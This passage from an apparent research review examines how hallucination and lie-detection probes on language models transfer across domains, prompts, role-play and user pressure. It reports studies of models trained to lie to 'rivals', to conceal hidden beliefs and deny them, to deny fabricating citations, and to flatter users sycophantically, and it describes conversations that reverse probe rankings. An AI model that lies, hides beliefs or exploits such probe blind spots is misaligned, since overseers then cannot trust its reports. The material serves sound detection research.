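Changing the model seems to reduce a detector's performance less than the other changes do. Obeso and colleagues found only small losses when they tested their probes on other models' answers. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found something similar on trivia. Each detector usually did best on its own model's answers, but the detector built on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, was typically the most accurate on any given model's answers.

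### Six domains, five models

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* tests the widest range of material. The researchers selected H-neurons by Gao and colleagues' method in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. They trained one classifier for each model and dataset, then tested it on held-out answers from all six datasets. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test domains matched and 0.563 when they didn't. The gap appeared in every model, ranging from 0.16 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.29 in Phi-3.5 mini.

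This table gives the average over the five models, with the training domain on the left and its answer format in brackets.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Finance | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (free text) | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal (five options) | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance (three labels) | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
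| Science (four options) | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral (two labels) | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code (two labels) | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

These domains differ in task as well as subject. The finance questions ask for the sentiment of a sentence from financial news, the moral ones ask whether an action is wrong, and the code ones ask whether a function has a security flaw. Calling a neutral sentence positive is a classification mistake, which a model can avoid without any stored fact. Only the general questions, which come from TriviaQA, ask for a written factual answer. The gap of 0.22 therefore combines the effects of changing the subject and changing the task.

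Transfer is best between law and science, reaching 0.873 in one direction and 0.845 in the other in Mistral 7B. The researchers suggest that this is because both subjects rely on structured logical reasoning. But these are also the only two multiple-choice sets, so the shared format explains the result equally well. The moral and code sets also share a format and barely transfer, though the code classifier scores only 0.585 on code itself, so it is unlikely to work well on another domain. With code excluded, classifiers still score higher within a domain (0.82 on average) than across domains (0.59).

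Some classifiers scored well below the chance level of 0.5 when tested in another domain. One trained on Phi-3.5 mini's legal answers scored 0.256 on 192 of the model's moral judgements, too far below 0.5 to be an accident. The researchers infer that some neurons predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another.

A detector may simply be picking up which label the model chose. Suppose a model calls 90 of 100 functions vulnerable when only half are, and is right about the ten it calls safe. All 40 of its errors are then "vulnerable" answers. A classifier that detected only the chosen label would score 0.58, and could easily do worse than chance on a dataset where the model favours a different label. Training a classifier on the chosen label alone would show how much of the detector's signal comes from it.

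The individual scores are also noisy, because each is based on between 26 and 264 test answers. On the 26 moral judgements from Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier trained on trivia scored 0.876, while the one trained on moral judgements scored 0.805. The same model's finance classifier scored 0.890 in the main results and 0.662 in the robustness checks. Averaged over all models and domains, the two sets of within-domain scores almost agree, at 0.783 and 0.793, so the average gap is reliable, though its cause is much less certain.

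### Where probes do transfer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained probes on short true and false statements about six topics, including inventors, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary, then tested the probes on question-and-answer pairs, which the training data did not contain. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes worked on trivia, on the expert questions in MMLU, and on answers and summaries based on a supplied text. On MMLU, they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU.

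Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a lenient standard. A filtering test gives a better idea of how strong the signal was. The model wrote 20 answers to each trivia question, and the researchers kept those that the probe rated more likely true than false. This kept 80.3% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1%, which means the filter removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. Although most wrong answers remained, this is a useful result for a probe that was not trained on any questions.

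Transfer was also better in more capable models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes worked on none of the six topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The H-neuron test included no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so it may understate how well detectors transfer in larger models. It also used a small selection of neurons, while Bao and colleagues' probes used the whole hidden state.

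Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, help reconcile the two results. They trained linear probes on three models' own answers to seven datasets. The probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) but not between these and biology or mathematics. Other studies also found that probes transfer fairly well within question answering. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports a loss of only 5 to 16 percentage points when probes trained on TriviaQA are applied to conversational questions or obscure entities. In the H-neuron replication on Gemma, transfer between sets of short factual questions gave above-chance ranking.

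Mrykhin and Malykh tested a larger change of domain. Their method inserts a few extra vectors among the model's input tokens and trains them together with a linear probe, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The table compares the detector's AUROC on in-domain data, for Qwen3 8B, with results for Gemma 3 12B when the detector was trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third.

| Test set | Answer format | Familiar data, new method | Unfamiliar data, linear probe | Unfamiliar data, new method |
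|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | short text | 0.856 | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | worked solution and a number | 0.839 | 0.568 | 0.516 |
| MedQA (medicine) | one letter | 0.734 | 0.512 | 0.527 |

The extra inputs helped on trivia, hurt on mathematics and made little difference on medicine. The columns come from two different models, so comparing them doesn't give the exact loss, but most of the scores on unfamiliar data are close to chance. Subject and format again changed together. The poor result on mathematics contrasts with Obeso and colleagues' success on MATH but fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that detectors transfer poorly between different skills.

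### When the ranking survives but the cut-off fails

A detector can rank statements well in a new domain and still misclassify them. If the new domain shifts every hidden state h by the same vector m, a linear probe's output, w·h + b, changes by w·m. Suppose the outputs for a true and a false statement were −1 and +1, giving probabilities of falsehood of 0.27 and 0.73. If w·m is 3, the outputs become 2 and 4, and the probabilities 0.88 and 0.98. The AUROC is unchanged because the shift preserves the ranking, but a cut-off of 0.5 now flags both statements as false.

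The best cut-off also depends on the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong. In Cherif's tests, the models gave wrong answers to 2.5% of questions from ARC-Challenge, 74% from Natural Questions and 93% from TruthfulQA. He chose the cut-off with the best F1 on one dataset and applied it to the others. This table shows the average F1 over his six detectors. The last column, calculated from the base rates, shows the F1 of a detector that flags every answer.

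| Test set | Cut-off from ARC-Challenge | Cut-off from Natural Questions | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Natural Questions | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

On TruthfulQA, flagging every answer would have scored higher than the detector's 0.85, so that score is not evidence of successful transfer. On ARC-Challenge, the cut-off from Natural Questions is almost useless because nearly every flag is a false alarm. Cherif's detectors read only the models' output, so these results don't show whether detectors that read hidden states transfer, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

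The ranking of methods also varied between his datasets. Self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.71 on TruthfulQA and 0.72 on ARC-Challenge, but 0.56 on Natural Questions. An entailment classifier, which checks whether the evidence implies each claim, scored 0.62 on TruthfulQA but 0.41 on Natural Questions. The highest score, 0.93 for self-consistency on ARC-Challenge, is based on only five wrong answers.

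### Three explanations for the gap

The first explanation is that models have separate mechanisms for error in different domains. The six-domain paper leans toward this explanation and suggests that each domain has its own stored knowledge or reasoning circuits. Azizian and colleagues also found that probes for different tasks point in different directions, with cosine similarities mostly below 0.5, and that sparse probes for different tasks used almost entirely different entries of the hidden state.

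Neither finding is conclusive. A cosine of 0.4 is far from a right angle in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The ordinary cosine also counts entries that hardly vary and so can't affect a probe's decisions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight it by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

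cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But if the first entry of the model's internal state has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01 and the two are uncorrelated, the cosine weighted by these variances is 0.998, and the probes would rank nearly every statement the same way. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

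A second explanation is that a common error signal exists, but probes learn cues specific to their training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that the type of task was such a cue in RAGTruth. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of responses that turned structured data into text, but in only 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. A rule that flagged every data-to-text response and no others had an AUROC of 0.712, slightly above the 0.704 for Azaria and Mitchell's detector. A linear probe could identify the data-to-text task perfectly from the hidden states.

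When Dubanowska and colleagues moved a linear probe from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.51. The 0.80 exaggerates the drop, because the probe scored only 0.64 to 0.69 within each RAGTruth task and apparently owed the rest to differences between tasks. Rathmayr and colleagues' stronger probes still averaged 0.86 within tasks, so those differences can't account for everything that probes detect.

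The third explanation is that a single dataset is too narrow to reveal a signal it shares with others. Ying and colleagues tested this with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. They failed on some kinds of falsehood that a model produces on instruction or to flatter the user, but a probe trained on all the data together also worked on those. The researchers conclude that both general and specialised truth directions exist.

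They also erased everything a linear probe could use to recognise truth in one kind of statement. Probes then retrained on the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own kind, but transferred to some kinds and failed on others. Different kinds of truth therefore seem to share part of their signal, which is good evidence against completely separate mechanisms, at least for statements supplied to the model in a similar short format.

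The success of joint training is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, because a probe trained on every domain could add up several specialised signals, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B, most of the specialised directions made right answers slightly more probable relative to wrong ones, while the general direction had the opposite effect.

A better experiment would vary subject and format separately. Researchers could take facts from medicine, law, geography and history, and ask about each one in an open, a multiple-choice and a true-or-false question. The tested model would write every answer, and one grader would label them all. Each combination of subject and format would contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, matched for length and chosen option.

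If each subject has its own mechanism, a probe should fail on a new subject even in a familiar format, no matter how many other subjects it has trained on. If probes rely on dataset-specific cues, the matching should lower their scores on familiar combinations of subject and format, bringing them closer to their scores on unfamiliar ones. If the cause is narrow training, scores on unfamiliar combinations should rise as the training set covers more combinations while staying the same size.

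Existing results suggest that detectors rely on both shared signals and dataset-specific cues. Changing the subject within general factual questions reduces performance only slightly, which is hard to explain if every subject has its own mechanism. Prompt wording can also affect transfer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), instructing the model to assess truth raised the AUROC of one probe trained on arithmetic from a weak score to 0.96 on factual statements, but transfer to harder tasks still failed.

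### Mixed data, new labels and recalibration

More varied training data can help a detector work in new domains. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a probe trained on TruthfulQA alone was 82% accurate there but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets. Training on 41 datasets from different tasks raised accuracy on those eight to about 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model to judge the answers. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

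Azizian and colleagues had less success. Probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on it directly, and a more complex network with 16 specialised parts did no better. Having far fewer datasets than Liu and colleagues may explain the difference. Azizian and colleagues also used the models' own answers, while Liu and colleagues used answers supplied to the models, many of them false answers that GPT-4 was asked to write. Some of Liu and colleagues' improvement could come from learning what such answers have in common.

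Labels from the new domain help more reliably. When Liu and colleagues added as many as 800 training examples from each test dataset, their logistic regression's average accuracy rose from 69% to 79%. More than half of this gain came from two sets of news summaries. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose only from 71% to 75%. The ten examples per dataset in their other result came from the 41 training datasets, so that result doesn't show that ten labels from a hospital would be enough to adapt a detector to medicine.

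Recalibration needs fewer labels because it adjusts only two numbers. If s is the probe's original result, the new probability is

P(false) = sigmoid(a·s + c)

In the earlier example, setting a to 1 and c to −3 would undo the shift exactly. As long as a is positive, recalibration keeps the statements in the same order, so it can't fix a probe whose AUROC has fallen to 0.51. A developer also can't safely set c from unlabelled scores alone. A higher average could mean that the domain shifts every score upward or that it contains more false statements, and these require opposite corrections.

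A stricter cut-off can make a probe accept fewer wrong answers on an unfamiliar task, but the probe also rejects more right ones. Azizian and colleagues used conformal prediction to try to keep a probe from accepting more than 30% of wrong answers on such a task. With an ordinary cut-off, the probe accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A version designed for multiple tasks reduced these figures to 9% and 23%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of right answers, compared with 52% under the ordinary cut-off.

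Some researchers try to find signals that depend less on the domain. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) reads all layers together, and *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) adds token probabilities to the hidden states. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, continue the conversation for 20 turns, score each reply with Azaria and Mitchell's detector and look for the sharpest swing:

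spike = max |sₖ₊₁ − 2sₖ + sₖ₋₁|

Here sₖ is the score of reply k. Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give a spike of 1.3, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 gives 0. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the spike. Deng and colleagues report that the average spike was more than twice as high after a hallucination as after a correct answer, and that their method transferred better than existing detectors. But the method generates 19 extra replies, so it loses the main practical advantage of a probe, which is that it needs little computation.

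A developer needs labels from the new domain to know whether any remedy worked, and needs more of them when errors are rarer. With 50 labelled errors, an estimated recall of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Finding 50 errors by checking random answers would take about 70 checks at the error rate Cherif measured on Natural Questions, but about 2,000 at the rate he measured on ARC-Challenge. Checking mostly high-scoring answers would find errors faster, but it would miss the confident errors that the detector scores low and so overstate the detector's recall.

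## Whether a detector holds when the prompt misleads or pressures the model

A detector can also fail on familiar material if the prompt changes how the model answers. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It may be making an honest mistake, because it learned the wrong city or is guessing. It may be following an instruction to lie or to play a character who gets geography wrong. Or it may have been misled by the context, such as a document that names Sydney as the capital or a user who insists on it.

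A factuality detector should catch both honest mistakes and falsehoods prompted by misleading input, because the model presents both as fact. Role-play is less clear. A novelist who asks for a flat-earther's speech doesn't need a warning, but someone who reads the speech without the prompt might. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) argues for flagging role-played falsehoods too, since readers see the same false content whatever the model's reason for writing it.

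A lie detector has a narrower target, because a lie is usually defined as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, which excludes honest mistakes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks often confused a lack of knowledge with deception.

Misled answers fall between the two, because the model may be able to answer correctly in another context. Simhi and colleagues produced such errors just by changing how they introduced a question. *Squish and Release* (2026) describes a model that rejects a false premise when asked about it directly, but builds on it when a later task in the conversation assumes it. Scaling H-neurons slightly changed a similar behavior, compliance with invented passages.

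### How the prompt moves the truth direction

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared probes trained on bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with probes trained on the same statements in a prompt, placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, the directions from the two kinds of probe were almost at right angles. But the directions from prompts that asked for the judgement in different words were closely aligned with one another.

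When the researchers kept "Is the following correct?" but dropped the "Answer" cue, the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements, so the question alone was not enough to cause the change. When they kept the cue and replaced the question with a meaningless sentence, the direction still moved a long way, though less than with the question. A plausible explanation is that the cue makes the model prepare a reply, so the last hidden state mixes an assessment of the statement with the choice of the next word.

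Right angles between probe directions may also exaggerate the practical effect, because Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to transfer. In a direct test, probes trained on bare statements did much worse on the prompted versions of simple facts at some layers but not at others. On statements that required counting, such as how many of five cities are in Germany, the drop in performance was large and consistent.

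Adding a passage to the prompt also changes the direction that separates true from false completions. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) subtracted the hidden state for a false completion from the hidden state for a true one, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, and measured the angle between the two differences. In all four models tested, the angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and fell sharply in the middle ones. In three of them it grew again in later layers. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. A middle layer therefore looks like the safest place to read the direction, but the shift is still larger when the context conflicts with the model's knowledge, which is when a detector is most useful.

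A conversation can even reverse a probe's ranking of true and false answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's yes-or-no answers to basic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. After they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

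Adding opposite-day examples to the training data made the probe robust to that prompt, but not to others. The researchers replayed a scripted conversation in which the model talks about the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The improved probe still ranked answers to basic science questions correctly, but it reversed its ranking on questions about the conversation's topic. It similarly reversed its ranking in a conversation about whether the model was conscious, where the right answers are more debatable. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

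These results are a particular problem for monitoring, because most claims in a conversation are about its topic. A developer who tested the probe with general science questions halfway through the conversation would find nothing wrong.

### When the true answer is also the expected one

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how a probe's ranking can reverse even though the truth is still present in the hidden states. In his experiment, the system prompt states a secret bit, either 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. There are four possible cases:

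| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the secret bit using only conversations with allies. The bit and the prescribed answer are always the same in those conversations, so a probe that reads either one will be right every time. On rivals, a probe that reads the bit has an AUROC of 1, while one that reads the prescribed answer has an AUROC of 0. A probe that responds to both equally, as in the last column, would separate the ally cases perfectly but give both rival cases the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

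We can tell which of these the probe has learned by adding rival examples labelled with the true bit, but not by adding more ally examples. Only a probe that reads the bit gets all four rows right.

Jayabahu tested probes on Gemma 2 9B after training the model with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, while a probe trained on both had an AUROC of 1.000. Reversing the first probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.994, so the hidden states clearly still contained the truth, though the first result alone might suggest that the model had hidden or lost it.

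The mixed training set had about twice as many examples, so some of the gain could come from its size. It also needed labelled lies, which a developer may not have. Most importantly, the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on mixed data still reached 1.000 in the deeper layers of one Gemma model, but no model lied reliably in this version.

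Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe for each prompt can exaggerate the prompt's effect. He gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts for the same game. Probes retrained for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on allies. The right angles in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also come from probes retrained for each prompt, so they don't show how much the model's own representation changed.

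Most training data for factuality probes resembles the ally cases, because the true answer is also the one the prompt asks for. Negation creates a similar ambiguity. If every training statement is affirmative, the true ones always pair a city with the correct country. But a true negated statement, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", pairs a city with the wrong country. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones at layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, but worked on both in the middle layers.

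### Falsehoods in role-play

von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on more natural language. They had three models play 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each question had one true answer, which the model wrote as a normal assistant, and one false answer, which it wrote in character. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly as an assistant.

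In their simplest test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. A probe can do well on this test just by recognising the character's prompt, since every answer after that prompt is false. The researchers therefore also put both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests check whether a probe mistakes something else for truth:

- **Likelihood:** earlier rounds of a game reward wrong answers, so the model gives the next wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
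- **Persona belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives the AUROC for six probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
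|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format, read at the end of the turn | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
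| Statements plus answers that defy an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first probe read the last token of each statement and did little better than chance on role-play, with an AUROC of 0.628. Reading the marker that closes the model's turn instead raised the AUROC to 0.900, so much of the failure came from where the probe read the hidden states. Putting the training statements in chat format gave no further improvement on this test.

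But this fix doesn't work equally well on every model. On Gemma 3 27B, the chat-format probe scored 0.735, below the original probe's 0.840. On Gemma 4 31B, it scored 0.672, which fell to 0.215 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

The compliance results are the most worrying for factuality detection. All but one of the existing probes had an AUROC below 0.4 on this test with Llama, and the exception ranked most role-play answers in the wrong order. Such a detector might flag a correct answer because it is in the wrong format, or miss a false answer that follows the format.

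The researchers' own probe, in the last row, uses the same remedy as Jayabahu's mixed training. In one example, a system prompt tells the model to answer "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both "Yes" and "No" as replies and labels them by their truth, so the probe can't learn to detect obedience instead. The improvement on role-play is more convincing than the perfect scores on the last three tests, which are unsurprising because the researchers designed the training data to separate truth from the cues in those tests.

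The probe's average AUROC was at least 0.900 on all three models, but it scored only 0.693 on the Harry Potter wizard with Gemma 3 when the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt. There may also be misleading cues that nobody has tested. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three cue tests but only 0.171 when true and false answers shared the character's prompt.

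Role-play often seems to leave the model's own assessment of the facts intact. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, then used a probe to rate the truth of claims that people of the time believed, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised the probe's ratings of these outdated beliefs by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly more broadly, had a larger effect, raising the ratings of false claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed those responsible by 0.28.

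This is encouraging for detection, since the truth seems to remain readable from the model's internal states while it plays a character. But Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's message, so their results don't show how a probe would score falsehoods that the model wrote in character.

### Pressure from a user

A model may also change a correct answer because the user disagrees, which researchers call sycophancy. Ying and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note that the user had a relevant PhD and preferred a particular answer. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 at distinguishing cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own.

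This result may understate how well probes detect false answers, because the labels record whether the model abandoned its first answer, not whether its final answer was wrong. Chat training also seems to make sycophancy harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on other kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, concludes more hopefully that the model registers the user's error and agrees anyway. In twelve models, he ranked attention heads by how strongly they responded to false statements and, separately, to users' false beliefs. The top heads in the two lists overlapped by 40% to 87%. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its factual accuracy barely changed (69% to 70%).

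The two findings are compatible, because the same heads can write information in different directions for different tasks. Pandey also measured the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had replied. His results therefore show that the model can detect a user's mistake, but not that a factuality probe would flag the model's own sycophantic answer.

Steering gives further evidence that accuracy and resistance to pressure are partly separate. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering Gemma 3 along a truthful direction made its answers more accurate both before and after the user objected, but did little to stop it from changing right answers to wrong ones. Steering along a direction specific to sycophancy reduced those changes with little effect on accuracy. So a detector meant to work under pressure probably needs to be trained on examples of pressure,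 as Ying and colleagues' jointly trained probe was.

### What tests of lie detectors say about honest error

The broadest test of lie detectors is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It covered four detectors and 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The researchers gave each model trivia questions with a prompt that encouraged either honesty or lying, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

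The researchers then trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. For example, one model believes that the user is female and uses feminine verb forms when translating the user's words into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies for which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, because they found little evidence that most earlier models of this kind held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

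The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
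| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the cut-off, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. A detector that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it ranks lies above honest answers fairly well. The first probe still ranked them better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.75.

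A fourth detector, a separate language model that read the reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers had selected lies visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Inputs optimised to defeat a detector could make performance even worse, but these tests did not include any.

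These results are weak evidence of how often a probe would catch an honest mistake. The trivia test excludes questions the model gets wrong under a neutral prompt, and a perfect lie detector should ignore honest mistakes because the model doesn't believe they are false. One model was trained to invent academic citations, but it was then asked whether it fabricated citations, and the test scored its denial rather than the citations. The balanced accuracies of 0.52 on trained lies and 0.85 on prompted lies are therefore no reason to revise the scores that factuality probes achieved on ordinary errors.

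The results are more relevant to misled answers, because the model's hidden states may still contain the right answer. The problems with cut-offs, labels and misleading cues also apply to any probe.

Some work on lying also uses a signal that could help detect honest errors. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that falsely deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. In this setting, a lie and an honest denial can be the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Directions based on honest and deceptive characters mostly followed the wording of the reply, so they separated identical sentences poorly.

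The researchers therefore built another direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same denial. It separated lies from identical honest denials in two of four models and narrowly in a third. A hallucination detector would need to flag the reverse, a confident answer when the hidden states suggest that the model doesn't have one. Such a detector could catch a guess, but it might miss a false answer that the model has learned, because the hidden states could still indicate that the model has an answer.
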